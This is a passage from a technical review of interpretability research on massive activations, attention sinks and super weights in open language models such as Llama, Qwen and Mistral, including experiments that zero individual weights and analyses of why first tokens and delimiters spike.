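When the value in channel 894 is large, the block's output is therefore nearly a scalar multiple of column 1417. The angle between the limiting output and the column is about 0.3 degrees. The column has a few very large entries, and their positions determine the spike channels. Columns 0 and 1, plotted for comparison, have smaller maxima and no such pattern.

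### Doubling the value

Massive activations in Llama 3.2 1B reach about 400 when the gating channel holds roughly 8.8. If only the square term contributed, doubling that value to 17.6 would quadruple the spike to about 1,600. A value of 1.029, the largest on the other four tokens, would produce only 5 or 6. An input about nine times larger would thus give an output more than 70 times larger, which makes the spike seem abrupt even though the inputs differ much less.

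The theorem describes a limit that a real vector can't reach, because RMSNorm fixes the vector's length (about 45 for 2,048 channels, before the learned factors) and so bounds every channel. At 8.8, the terms that grow more slowly may still matter. An intervention by Mao and colleagues suggests how much. They overwrote channel 894 of the first token at the input of the step-up block with values between −25 and 25, for ten ordinary sentences. They then measured the first token's share of attention in the next layer, averaged over all heads and positions.

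Without intervention, the first token received 89 percent of the attention, and its share stayed near that level for every value down to −2.5. At −7.5 and below, the share was about 46 percent, and at −25 the massive activations were gone.

With channel 894 at zero, the attention sink was still at full strength, so other channels must also push the vector towards the spike. If the sink collapses roughly when the gate closes, those channels together contribute as much as an extra 2.5 to 7.5 in channel 894 would. Because the gate and up rows are nearly parallel, doubling channel 894 from 8.8 to 17.6 would then multiply the spike by about 2.4 to 3.2, instead of by 4 as it would if channel 894 acted alone. This is a rough estimate from a measurement of attention, but it suggests that channel 894 is the largest part of the trigger and not all of it.

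### The random-input test

Mao and colleagues also tested whether the trigger depends on meaningful input. They drew all 2,048 input values at random from a Pareto distribution, which produces a few very large values, and gave each a random sign. They then swapped the largest value into channel 894 and fed the vector to the step-up block, which produced massive activations. In the controls, they swapped the largest value into channel 0 or channel 1742 instead, and the spikes did not appear.

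The controls show that whether a large value creates a spike depends on which channel it is in. Drawing inputs from distributions with more extreme values raised the largest output from about 40 to about 400. This supports a response that grows with the input, but it does not show whether the growth is quadratic, because changing the distribution changes all the channels at once. The controls also tested only two of the other 2,047 channels. The coefficients calculated from the weights cover every channel, so they are better evidence that channel 894 is exceptional.

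Mao and colleagues repeated the analysis on five more models. The table counts layers from one, and channels and columns from zero.

| Model | Layer | Gating channel | Sign of the trigger | Dominant columns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2 | 894 | positive | 1417 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 310 | positive | 7890, 10411 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B (built on Llama) | 2 | 717 | positive | 198, 2427 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 2 | 1395 | negative | 3295, 3750, 5601 |
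| Ministral 3 3B | 3 | 2 | negative | 0, 2 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | negative | 1368, 11696 |

The single-column result holds only for Llama 3.2 1B. In the other models, two or three columns contribute, and they resemble each other, so their sum preserves the spike pattern. This resemblance is partly a result of the method, because Mao and colleagues took the three columns with the largest coefficients and then dropped any whose direction differed clearly from that of the measured output.

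QwQ-32B fits this account less well. Several of the channels that differed most between the first and second tokens already had massive activations at the block's input, so Mao and colleagues went down the list until they found a channel that was not a spike channel. If the spikes were already present, the block they chose can't be the only source.

### Where the two accounts disagree

Mao and colleagues object that SiLU does not behave like the identity function in most models. They compared the first token's gate products before and after SiLU, as Sun, Canziani and colleagues had. If SiLU left the products unchanged, both numbers in the table would be 1.

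| Model | Cosine similarity | Ratio of lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.92 | 0.77 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| Ministral 3 3B | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.23 | 0.16 |

Sun, Canziani and colleagues judge that only Llama 2 7B, the model they analyse in detail, approximately satisfies the assumption. They say that other models share the general mechanism but differ in its details, and their results for the norms of $U_k$ cover only Llama models.

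The Qwen figures rule out a derivation that treats SiLU as the identity for all hidden units. If SiLU kept positive gate products and set negative ones to zero, the cosine similarity would equal the square root of the positive products' share of the total squared size. A cosine of 0.23 corresponds to a share of about 5 percent, so most of the squared size in Qwen2.5 1.5B seems to lie in hidden units that SiLU shuts off. The matrix $U_k$ treats these units as active, so the quadratic form could be badly wrong in such a model.

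However, the spike needs only a few hidden units, and the comparison covers all of them. SiLU leaves a large positive gate product almost unchanged, whatever the other products are. In Llama 3.2 3B, Anand and colleagues found a fixed set of hidden units whose gate products were large and positive on every sink token and negative on the other tokens, so SiLU let their values through only on the sink tokens. The identity approximation can therefore be accurate for the units that write the spike even if it fails across all hidden units. In that case, summing over only the active units would give a usable quadratic form. Neither group reports the comparison for those units alone, which would test this directly.

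Another difference is that $\lambda_k (s \cdot \tilde h)^2$ stays the same when $\tilde h$ changes sign. With channel 894 at −25, the formula would give a spike about eight times as large as at 8.8. Mao and colleagues found no massive activations at −25, which the theorem explains because the gate of hidden unit 1417 is closed. This does not contradict Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who claim the approximation only for vectors that occur on actual spike tokens, but their formula needs the added condition that the gate is open.

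Mao and colleagues also argue that the earlier account neglects the input to the block. This is only partly fair, since Sun, Canziani and colleagues do examine how the first token and delimiters come to align with the direction $s$. The main open difference is that, unlike Mao and colleagues, they do not single out a channel. The eigenvector $s$ can spread over all 4,096 channels of Llama 2 7B. Channel 310 may be its largest coordinate, or most of it, but neither paper reports the channel's share. If that share is large, the two groups have found the same direction in different ways.

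The eigenvalue analysis and the theorem both imply that, when one hidden unit dominates, each output channel is proportional to its entry in that unit's column of the down-projection. Both also imply that the spike grows roughly with the square of the input's component along one direction, which the weights determine.

### The singular-vector account

Wang and colleagues had earlier reached a similar explanation using a different method. They approximated the feed-forward block with a single matrix $F$, the product of the learned normalization factors, a least-squares linear fit to the SiLU step, and the down-projection.

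Any matrix can be split into input directions (right singular vectors), output directions (left singular vectors) and stretch factors (singular values). The matrix turns a vector along an input direction into one along the matching output direction, multiplied by the stretch factor. Wang and colleagues scaled each input direction of $F$ to length 1 and fed it to the real feed-forward block in layer 2 of Llama 2 7B. Only the one with the largest stretch factor produced a very long output. They call the line along that input direction the explosion subspace.

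In tests with real tokens, any token placed first had a component of about 1.5 along this direction just before the feed-forward block. The same token placed second had a much smaller component, except for the few tokens, such as the full stop, that also develop spikes at other positions. The input to the block therefore depends on the token's position.

The linear approximation also predicts the direction of the output. Wang and colleagues took 1,000 passages of WikiText and collected every vector longer than 500 from all layers of Llama 2 7B. The average angle between two of these vectors was 3.1 degrees. They also built a linear approximation of all of layer 2, including attention, and calculated its leading output direction from the weights. This direction was 6.05 degrees from the average direction of the long vectors. Two unrelated vectors in 4,096 dimensions would be nearly perpendicular,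 so this is close agreement for a method that runs no text through the model.

The predicted direction can help trace a model's ancestry. In a comparison of open models, the angles between their predicted directions grouped Llama 3.1 8B with Llama 3 8B, and the chat model Vicuna 1.5 with Llama 2 rather than with earlier Vicuna versions. These groupings match what the developers published.

Wang and colleagues subtracted each vector's component along the trigger direction just before the feed-forward block of layer 2. The long vectors disappeared, and the model produced random text. This shows that the block cannot create the spike without that component. The experiment is weaker evidence about what the spike does later, because the subtraction also changes everything else the block computes from that direction.

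A linear approximation cannot explain the size of the spike. Doubling the input to a matrix doubles the output, and reversing the input's sign reverses the output's sign, so a large negative value in the gating channel should produce a spike of the opposite sign. In Llama 3.2 1B, the spike vanished instead. The singular vectors locate the input and output directions well, but the squaring and the gate account for the spike's size and sign.

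Wang and colleagues also found that some tokens' hidden units are already extremely large inside the block, after the gate and up products are multiplied together and before the values reach the residual stream. This matters for quantization, which stores numbers with fewer bits. A common method represents all the values passed to a matrix as 8-bit integers with a single step size. The largest value sets this step, so one outlier makes it too coarse for the other values. Quantizing Llama 3 8B this way raised its perplexity from 6.22 to 63.31. Perplexity fell to 10.86 when Wang and colleagues used higher precision for only the down-projections of the blocks that create and remove the spikes. In Llama 2 7B, the same change lowered it from 9.84 to 6.75, compared with 5.38 without quantization.

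### The learned factors in RMSNorm

The formulas so far leave out the gain, RMSNorm's learned factor for each channel, so they don't show its contribution to the spike. Shi and colleagues examined the gain separately in Qwen3 4B.

After the gains are applied, a token's normalized vector is longer if its large values lie in channels with large gains. Suppose a model has four channels with gains of 3, 1, 1 and 1. The vectors (2, 0, 0, 0) and (1, 1, 1, 1) both have a length of 2, as RMSNorm requires. After the gains they become (6, 0, 0, 0) and (3, 1, 1, 1), with lengths of 6 and about 3.5. If both vectors pointed in the trigger direction, a block that squares its input would produce a spike about three times as large for the first as for the second.

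In Qwen3 4B, Shi and colleagues measured the length of each token's vector after the normalization step. Before layer 7, the first token's vector was similar in length to the others, but in layer 7 it was much longer. The share of its squared length in the channels with the largest gains was also clearly higher in layer 7 than for the other tokens. Its values across the channels resembled the pattern of the gains more closely than the other tokens' values did.

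They then measured how concentrated the vector was on a few values as it passed through the three matrices of the feed-forward block. For all three matrices, the difference between the first token and the others was largest in layer 7. Normalization thus favours the first token, and the feed-forward block then amplifies it much more.

Shi and colleagues removed the feed-forward block and the normalization step before it from layer 7, one at a time. Without the feed-forward block, other blocks still raised the first token's values in the middle of the network, but the rise faded in deeper layers, so this block is necessary for a lasting spike. Without the normalization step, the spike lasted through the network but was much smaller.

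The second result doesn't isolate the effect of the gain, because removing RMSNorm removes both the learned factors and the rescaling to a fixed length, and either change could shrink the spike. Setting all the gains in that layer to the same value while keeping the rescaling would separate the two effects. Similarly, Mao and colleagues measured a value of 8.8 after the gain in channel 894 of Llama 3.2 1B, but their measurements don't show how much of it may come from a large learned factor and how much from the token's own value in that channel.

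## Why the first token and delimiters trigger the spike

The step-up block amplifies any vector close enough to its trigger direction, and it applies the same weights at every position. RMSNorm and the earlier feed-forward blocks also treat all positions alike. Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* that whatever sets the first token apart must come from attention. GPT-2 is different because it adds a learned vector for each position at the start, which makes the first position recognisable. Llama-style models add no such vector and encode position only by rotating queries and keys.

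### The first token's attention output

For a later token, every head mixes the values of several tokens. Let $V_i$ be the value matrix of head $i$ and $O_i$ the part of the block's final matrix that handles that head. The output of the whole attention block for token $t$ is then

$$F_{\text{attn}}(t) = \sum_i O_i \sum_{j \le t} A^{(i)}_{t,j}\, V_i\, \tilde h_j$$

The first token has only itself to attend to. Its softmax contains a single score, so the share is 1 whatever the score is, and the formula becomes

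$$F_{\text{attn}}(1) = \sum_i O_i V_i\, \tilde h_1 = M\,\tilde h_1, \qquad M = \sum_i O_i V_i$$

$M$ does not depend on the text, the queries, the keys or the rotations. Sun, Canziani and colleagues argue that $M$ steers first tokens towards the trigger direction in the attention blocks before the step-up block. $M$ applies to a later token only if every head gives all of that token's attention to the token itself.

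Training must have shaped $M$ and the early feed-forward blocks so that almost any token gains a component along the trigger direction, because a fixed matrix does not automatically map different vectors to the same direction. Wang and colleagues found such a component in Llama 2 7B for any token they placed first. Sun, Canziani and colleagues do not report how much of this component each early block contributes.

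### Trying every token in first place

Because of the causal mask, the first token's vector in every layer depends only on the token itself. Testing each vocabulary entry once in first position is therefore enough to determine the first token's vectors in any text. Sun, Canziani and colleagues did this for seven models.

| Model | Vocabulary entries | Spike tokens when first | Share | Exceptions |
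|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 32,000 | 31,887 | 99.65% | 113 |
| Llama 2 13B | 32,000 | 31,889 | 99.65% | 111 |
| Llama 3 8B | 128,256 | 127,956 | 99.77% | 300 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 152,064 | 149,587 | 98.4% | 2,477 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 152,064 | 149,645 | 98.4% | 2,419 |
| Qwen3 8B | 151,936 | 151,830 | 99.93% | 106 |
| Qwen3 14B | 151,936 | 151,824 | 99.93% | 112 |

The exceptions are mostly rare characters from scripts with little training text. Their entries in the lookup table are still close to their random initial values, probably because training seldom updated them. This fits the linear-map account, since $M$ could adapt only to tokens that occurred in the training text.

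The probe shows that being first is enough to trigger the spike in these models. It can't show that isolation is the reason, because the first token differs from the others in more than one way.

### Isolating a token in the middle of a text

Li and colleagues separated the effect of being first in the sequence from the effect of having no earlier tokens to attend to. In Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, they changed the attention mask so that the token at index 10 could not attend to anything before it, and left the attention of all later tokens unchanged. That token became a new attention sink. They measured the attention it received rather than its activations, so the token probably also had a spike, but the experiment did not show this directly.

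One explanation is that the attention output of a later token is a weighted average of value vectors, which varies less than a single vector does. With equal weights on $n$ independent vectors, the variance is $1/n$ that of a single vector. In random-token sequences run through Llama 2 7B, the averaged value vectors in the second layer varied far more at the first position than at later ones. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) reports the same imbalance at random initialization.

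To test whether this variation matters, Li and colleagues amplified it directly. With $o$ for the averaged output of the token at index 10 and $\mu$ for the mean over many random tokens, they replaced $o$ by

$$o' = \mu + \lambda\,(o - \mu)$$

As $\lambda$ increased, the token became a dominant sink. Multiplying the whole output $o$ by $\lambda$ did not have this effect. Li and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on variance rather than vector length.

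The two interventions differ only by a multiple of the mean output, since $\lambda o = o' + (\lambda - 1)\mu$. The control $\lambda o$ therefore contains the same amplified deviation as $o'$, plus 29 extra copies of the mean when $\lambda = 30$, the value used for Llama 3 8B. The next RMSNorm fixes the total length, so these copies reduce the deviation's share of the normalized vector. The experiment therefore suggests that the token's output must point away from the average output.

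Peng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Position Zero Special?*, emphasise length instead. In their simplified model, all value vectors have length 1 and the same cosine $\alpha$ with a shared direction, and are otherwise random. If a token distributes its attention with shares $p_j$, the expected squared length of its output $c$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert c\rVert^2 = \alpha^2 + (1-\alpha^2)\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_j p_j^2\Big]$$

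For the first token the sum is 1, the largest possible value. For attention spread evenly over $n$ tokens it is $1/n$. Measured lengths in the first layer, without a beginning-of-sequence marker, do fall with position:

| Model | Index 0 | Index 1 | Index 8 | Index 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1.04 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.11 | 1.05 |

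But the decline is gradual, and in Llama 3.2 1B the first two tokens differ in length by only 1 percent, so length alone can't explain a spike that appears on nearly every first token and rarely on a second one. The formula doesn't give the first token a distinctive direction either. Averaging value vectors removes their differences and keeps what they share, so in this model later tokens lie closer to the shared direction than the first token does.

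Li and colleagues trained models of 152 million parameters that normalize each head's output before the block's final matrix, which removes most of the difference in size between positions. Across four random seeds, the ratio of the largest channel to the average channel, averaged over the layers, fell from about 83 to 34. The size difference thus contributes to the extreme values, but a good part of them remained after most of it was removed.

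### How the first layer marks the token

Yona, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) give a more specific account for Llama 2 7B in *Interpreting the Repeated Token Phenomenon in Large Language Models*. In the model's first attention layer, a token's query is nearly perpendicular to its own key, so its attention score for itself is low and it attends to earlier tokens if there are any. The first token can attend only to itself, so its own value passes through heads that normally carry the values of other tokens.

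For many tokens, the output of a single attention head, which varies by token, is enough to mark them as first. Head 4 marks word fragments such as "Sch" and "Com", and head 30 marks words such as "elements" and "description". After this layer, a linear boundary separates first tokens from all others. Hidden unit 912 in the first feed-forward block also separates the two groups perfectly.

This could explain why the second token's output is almost as long as the first's. If the second token attends almost entirely to the first, it averages over very little, but the value it receives is the first token's rather than its own. The link is tentative because Peng and colleagues measured Llama 3 models, while Yona and colleagues found this first-layer behaviour only in Llama 2.

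In Llama 3.1 8B, the marking also begins in the first layer. Head 29 obscured the pattern, but when Peng and colleagues subtracted its contribution, first tokens formed a cluster in the up-projection of the first feed-forward block. After two layers, the vectors for the first tokens of 1,024 different texts all pointed in nearly the same direction.

### Long runs of one token

Models asked to repeat a word many times often stop repeating it and produce unrelated text. Yona and colleagues traced this failure to the mechanism that detects the first token.

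Suppose a text has $k$ tokens followed by $n$ copies of the same token. In the first layer, all copies have the same value vector $v$, because they come from the same table entry and the rotation doesn't affect values. If all attention scores lie between $-b$ and $b$, the $k$ earlier tokens together receive a share of at most

$$\varepsilon \le \frac{k\,e^{2b}}{n}$$

The head's output for the last copy is $(1-\varepsilon)\,v$ plus a remainder of size $\varepsilon$. As $n$ grows, this output approaches $v$, which is what the head would give a lone first token. Yona and colleagues prove that the limit holds for the transformer as a whole. Li and colleagues point out that averaging identical vectors does not reduce variance.

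In Llama 2 7B, the convergence was clearly visible for 500 copies of "cat", "dog", "the" or "bla" after a marker and a short prefix. A longer run then activates the same hidden units in the step-up block that respond to the first token:

| Model | Layer (from one) | Repeats needed | Hidden units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 3 | 450 | 7003 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 1,000 | 7890, 10411 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 2 | 4,000 | 198, 2427 |
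| Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 | 2 | 1,200 | 7310, 8572 |

Setting these units to zero greatly reduced the vector lengths of both the first token and the repeated tokens, so the units cause the growth in both cases. Oh and colleagues ranked hidden units by their size on the beginning-of-sequence marker and found the same pairs at the top for the last three models. Mao and colleagues also identified the same pair for Llama 2 7B from the weights.

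Under the theorem, a long run of one repeated token behaves like a lone first token, but the experiments have exceptions. In Llama 2 7B, "Another", "bit" and "dust" did not become sinks at any number of repetitions tested, although almost every token in the model's vocabulary spikes when it comes first. The runs may have been too short for these words. Yona and colleagues leave the cause open.

Peng and colleagues cite a finding by Gu and colleagues that the sink on the first token disappears in Llama and Mistral models when a text is a single token repeated throughout. This would be expected if every copy looks like a first token, since none then stands out.

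### Full stops and line breaks

Delimiters can also spike in the middle of a text, where they can attend to earlier tokens. Sun, Canziani and colleagues propose that they rarely do so because a delimiter's embedding is nearly parallel to the learned gains of RMSNorm, which makes its normalized vector unusually long in the early layers. Doubling the vector's length quadruples its attention score with itself, because both query and key double, but only doubles its scores with other tokens. In their account, the delimiter therefore attends mostly to itself in several heads, so the output is close to $M\tilde h$ and the delimiter follows the first token's route to the trigger direction.

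The evidence for delimiters is thinner than for the first token. Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the self-attention but report no measurements of it. Li and colleagues' mask experiment independently supports the second half of the argument, since an isolated token did become a sink. The first half has some indirect support from Oh and colleagues, who found that early layers in five models directed a lot of attention to the full stop before any sink had formed. An unusually long vector would explain this, because it raises the full stop's attention scores from other tokens as well as from itself. However, two of the five models, Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-mini, do not develop sinks on full stops, so early attention to a delimiter is not enough to produce one.

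Two observations in Llama 2 7B are harder to reconcile with the account. First, Yona and colleagues report that a token's query and key are nearly perpendicular in the first layer. If so, lengthening both does little to raise the token's score with itself, and other heads or the second layer would have to raise it. Second, only the first full stop or line break spikes. A second full stop would receive the same value vector from the first layer whether it attended to itself or to the first one, so the account gives no obvious reason why it does not spike.

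### Mistral 7B

In Oh and colleagues' Mistral 7B example, the first full stop has a spike and the first word, "Summer", does not. When a beginning-of-sequence marker is added in front of the text, the marker has the spike instead of the full stop. In Llama 2 7B, "Summer" and the full stop both have spikes without the marker. Adding it moves the spike from "Summer" to the marker, and the full stop keeps its spike.

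Mistral's full stop may attend to the marker when there is one and to itself otherwise. This would also explain why both tokens spiked when the marker came after the full stop, since the causal mask then prevents the full stop from attending to the marker.

Peng and colleagues measured how much models depend on the marker, using Gu and colleagues' sink ratio (in percent).

| Model | All layers, with marker | All layers, without | From layer 3, with marker | From layer 3, without |
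|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 93.7 | 89.4 | 95.4 | 95.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 90.3 | 79.5 | 91.5 | 90.9 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.1 | 89.8 | 96.7 | 96.7 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 87.5 | 1.9 | 87.9 | 1.9 |

Without the marker, the Llama models lose sinks only in the first two layers, where they are still identifying the first token, while Mistral loses nearly all of its sinks across all layers. This measure counts only attention to the first token, so it would miss sinks on a full stop. Mistral's predictions on these 64-token texts did not get worse without the marker, as perplexity fell from about 11.5 to 10.9.

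Peng and colleagues attribute the difference between Mistral and Llama to sliding-window attention, in which a token can attend only to a fixed number of recent tokens. The first token drops out of view once the window moves past it, so Mistral would have been less likely to develop a sink tied to the first position. Llama models have no window, so their first token stays visible throughout training. Peng and colleagues did not test this explanation by training models with and without a window.

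Mistral also complicates the repeated-token result. Yona and colleagues induced sinks in Mistral 7B Instruct with 1,200 repeats of a token, but if an ordinary word does not spike on its own, a long run of it should not either. Both findings could hold if some words do spike in first position in Mistral. Testing the model's full vocabulary could settle this.

### Why training might favour these tokens

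The mechanism explains how a model can recognise a first token, but not why training puts the spike there. The proposed reasons are conjectures.

One explanation is that every later token can attend to the first, whereas the 499 tokens before position 500 cannot attend to the token there. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) describes attention as a network of one-way links, in which the first token has links to all later tokens and receives none. Peng and colleagues likewise conjecture that training selects the first position because it is always in context, and Sun, Canziani and colleagues describe the first token as an easy reference that is available everywhere.

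*Attention Needs to Focus* (2026) put a fixed placeholder token at a chosen position in every training sequence. At early positions, such as position 2, the placeholder drew the attention sink away from the first token. Beyond about position 16, the sink returned to the first token. This suggests that early position matters, though the experiment concerns sinks and does not isolate visibility as the cause.

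Another conjecture is that these tokens spike because they have little meaning to lose. After normalization, a spike pushes the other channels towards zero, so later layers receive little of the token's content. A full stop has little content and a beginning-of-sequence marker has none, and the prediction made from that marker is the same for every text. The argument is weaker for an ordinary first word, which may be a name that the rest of the text depends on. The spikes that Owen and colleagues found on words such as "polished" also count against it.

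*Transformers Are Born Biased* proposes that the first token already stands out statistically when training begins, and that training builds on this difference. The difference comes from the causal mask, which Mistral 7B also uses, so it would not by itself explain why ordinary first words receive so little attention in that model.

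## Super weights, single parameters that a model cannot lose

The step-up block can write a spike only because its down-projection has a few very large entries. These entries are stored in the model file, so researchers can change one without changing anything else. *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* reports the effect of setting one such entry to zero in the first-generation Llama 7B.

### Removing one number from Llama 7B

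In code, Llama 7B's super weight is `layers[2].mlp.down_proj.weight[3968, 7003]`, which carries the output of hidden unit 7003 to channel 3968. Yu and colleagues set it to zero and ran the model on seven standard tests without further training. They also measured perplexity on C4, a collection of web pages, and on WikiText-2. As a control, they kept the super weight and zeroed the 7,000 largest other weights, some of which are larger than the super weight.

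| Version of Llama 7B | Mean accuracy, seven tests | Accuracy on LAMBADA | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.1% | 73.5% | 7.1 | 5.7 |
| Super weight zeroed | 35.1% | 0.5% | 764 | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other large weights zeroed | 69.2% | 69.9% | 7.6 | 6.1 |
| Super weight zeroed, spike restored | 50.1% | 12.8% | 476 | 721 |

Guessing would give a mean accuracy of roughly 30 percent, so a model that scores 35.1 percent has little of its ability left. Multiple-choice tests understate the damage because a broken model still picks the right option some of the time. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, accuracy fell almost to zero.

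### The search

The 7,000-weight control also shows why a list of the largest weights is a poor guide to the important ones. Yu and colleagues therefore search by activations:

1. Run the model once on a short prompt. For every layer, record the largest value that enters the down-projection and the largest value that leaves it.
2. Find a layer in which both values are far larger than in the other layers.
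3. Read off the coordinates. The position of the input spike is the hidden unit, which gives the column of the weight. The position of the output spike is the channel, which gives the row.
4. Set that weight to zero and start again, until the largest activations have mostly disappeared.

A caption in the paper swaps row and column, but the published coordinates follow the usual order.

Step 3 works because the output for each channel is a sum over hidden units. Let $X_{ik}$ be the value of hidden unit $k$ for token $i$, $W_{jk}$ the down-projection entry that connects this unit to channel $j$, and $Y_{ij}$ the output for that token and channel. If one hidden unit and the weight attached to it are both outliers, their product dominates the sum, and

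$$Y_{ij} \approx X_{ik} W_{jk}$$

Suppose hidden unit $k$ holds 400 and its weight to channel $j$ is 2, so their product is 800. If the other 11,007 products in the sum are each about 0.001, they add up to about 11 even when they all have the same sign. An output near 800 in channel $j$ therefore comes almost entirely from one weight. The position of the input spike gives that weight's column, and the position of the output spike gives its row.

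### Where the super weights are

Yu and colleagues found at most six super weights in any model. The table counts layers from one.

| Model | Layer | Channel (row) | Hidden unit (column) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 3 | 3968 | 7003 |
| Llama 13B | 3 | 2231 | 2278, 6939 |
| Llama 30B | 4 | 5633 | 12817, 17439 |
| Llama 30B | 11 | 5633 | 14386 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 | 2533 | 7890 |
| Llama 2 13B | 4 | 4743 | 7678 |
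| Mistral 7B | 2 | 2070 | 7310 |
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 1764 | 1710, 8041 |
| OLMo 7B | 2, 3, 8, 25 | 269 | 7467, 8275, 453, 2300 (one per layer) |
| Phi-3 mini | 3 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 808 |
| Phi-3 mini | 5 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 2723 |

The rows for Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B and Mistral 7B are spike channels that Sun, Chen and colleagues had found by looking only at activations. For the two Llama 2 models, the layers also match the step-up blocks.

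The six entries for Phi-3 mini cover every combination of three channels and two hidden units, as expected if a single hidden unit writes to all spike channels. Llama 2 7B has two spike channels, 2533 and 1415, so by the same reasoning column 7890 should have a second important entry in row 1415, but the list does not include one.

The super weights of Llama 2 7B Chat and Mistral 7B Instruct have the same coordinates as those of their base models, so instruction tuning evidently did not move them.

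### How much of the damage goes through the spike

Zeroing the super weight of Llama 7B makes the spike 75 percent smaller. This changes nothing before the down-projection, so the reduction where the spike first appears must equal the missing product $X_{ik}W_{jk}$. Other hidden units supplied the remaining spike, about a quarter of the original.

The remaining quarter of the spike is still far above ordinary values. Yu and colleagues were surprised that attention sinks persisted after they removed the super weights, even though the models no longer worked. The remaining spike may explain this. If it still dominates the token's normalized vector, the attention blocks receive nearly the same input as before.

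To test whether the super weight matters only because of the spike, they zeroed the weight and then restored the spike to its original size in the layer where it first appears. Mean accuracy rose from 35.1 percent to about 50 percent, which recovered 42 percent of the lost accuracy. They concluded that losing the spike accounts for much, but not all, of the damage.

The 42 percent figure is probably too high. For two of the seven tests, HellaSwag and Winogrande, the paper lists the same accuracy after the repair as for the unchanged model (56.93 and 70.01 percent). Full recovery to the second decimal on two tests is implausible when the other five recovered only about 31 percent of their loss, and it may be a copying error. Perplexity improved even less. On C4 it fell from 764 to 476, only a tenth of the way back to the original 7.1 on a logarithmic scale.

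One possible reason for the gap is that the super weight multiplies hidden unit 7003 on every token where that unit is active, while the repair restored a single value. If a full stop or another later token also had a spike, that spike would have stayed weakened. Yu and colleagues mention that the weight affects its channel on all tokens, but they did not repair the other tokens separately.

### Stopwords

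Yu and colleagues measured how removing the super weight changes a model's next-token probabilities, averaged over 500 passages from LAMBADA. In Llama 7B, zeroing the super weight made "the" about twice as likely, the full stop about five times as likely and the comma about ten times as likely. Content words became two to three times less likely. The probabilities shifted in the same direction in Mistral 7B and OLMo 7B.

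For the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", the intact model gave "cold" a probability of 81.4 percent. Without the super weight, the most likely next word was "the", at 9.0 percent.

Yu and colleagues conclude that super weights suppress stopwords, the very common words with little meaning of their own. The measurements also fit a general loss of information that leaves the model with only word frequencies to predict from. Stopwords and punctuation are the most frequent tokens in English, so they are the best guess without context. The experiment does not distinguish between these two explanations.

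### Making the weight larger

They also multiplied the super weights by factors from 0 to 3. In each of the four models with listed results, accuracy was slightly higher at some factor above 1. It rose from 70.12 to 70.51 percent in Llama 7B and by 0.1 points or less in Llama 13B, Llama 30B and Mistral 7B. They call the gain tiny but consistent. However, they picked the factor with the highest average accuracy on the same tests, and the best of several nearly equal settings will usually beat the original by a little even if scaling has no real benefit. It is safer to conclude that these models tolerate a somewhat larger super weight.

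### Massive weights

Oh and colleagues independently studied the same block and chose a different set of parameters. They take the $k$ hidden units that are largest on the beginning-of-sequence marker and call the corresponding rows of the gate and up matrices the top-$k$ massive weights. For Llama 3 8B and $k = 5$, these are 2 × 5 × 4,096 = 40,960 parameters, about 0.0005 percent of the model.

Both definitions lead to the same hidden units. In all four models that appear in both papers (Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 mini), the largest hidden unit in Oh and colleagues' ranking is the column of a super weight. Zeroing the gate and up rows of a hidden unit makes it zero on every token, so it contributes nothing to any channel, while zeroing a super weight cuts only the unit's connection to one channel.

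Oh and colleagues compared two changes to the step-up block. In the first, they zeroed the top five massive weights. In the second, they kept those five and zeroed all the other rows of the gate and up matrices, which hold several thousand times as many parameters. The table gives average perplexity on three text collections and average accuracy on five tests.

| Model | Unchanged | Top five zeroed | Everything else zeroed |
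|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 8.2; 73.0% | 123; 39.4% | 21.0; 71.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.4; 80.1% | 7,707; 38.9% | 6.9; 59.4% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6; 81.3% | 1,135; 38.1% | 5.8; 76.4% |

They infer that pretraining concentrates on the massive weights. The second change supports a narrower claim, that a network with dozens of other blocks can do without most of what this one block contributes, apart from the spike.

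Not every model breaks when these units are zeroed. Mixtral has alternative feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a router chooses among them for each token. In the second layer, the router sends the beginning-of-sequence marker almost entirely to one expert. Zeroing 50 units in that expert lowered accuracy considerably but did not break the model. The expert's largest unit is number 7310, the same as in Mistral 7B, which adds to the evidence that Mixtral began as a copy of Mistral 7B. Phi-3 medium coped with zeroing much better than Phi-3 mini. Oh and colleagues suspect the reason is longer training combined with dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network.

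Oh and colleagues found that Gemma 2 lost almost no performance even when they zeroed the entire gate and up matrices of the chosen layer. They attribute this to the model's extra normalization of each block's output.

A model can also be trained to work without its massive weights. During fine-tuning, Oh and colleagues randomly zeroed entries of the top five massive weights, with a probability that started at 80 percent and fell steadily to zero. They trained only a small set of added parameters, so the massive weights themselves didn't change. They then tested the model with the top three massive weights set to zero. After ordinary fine-tuning with a method called DoRA, the accuracy of Llama 3 8B fell from 76.1 to 40.3 percent in this test. With random zeroing during fine-tuning, it fell only from 76.4 to 72.7 percent. The protection was much weaker with LoRA, a related method, where accuracy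 in the test was 47.7 percent with random zeroing and 40.4 percent without it. A model thus depends on these weights partly because it was never trained to work without them.

### Super experts

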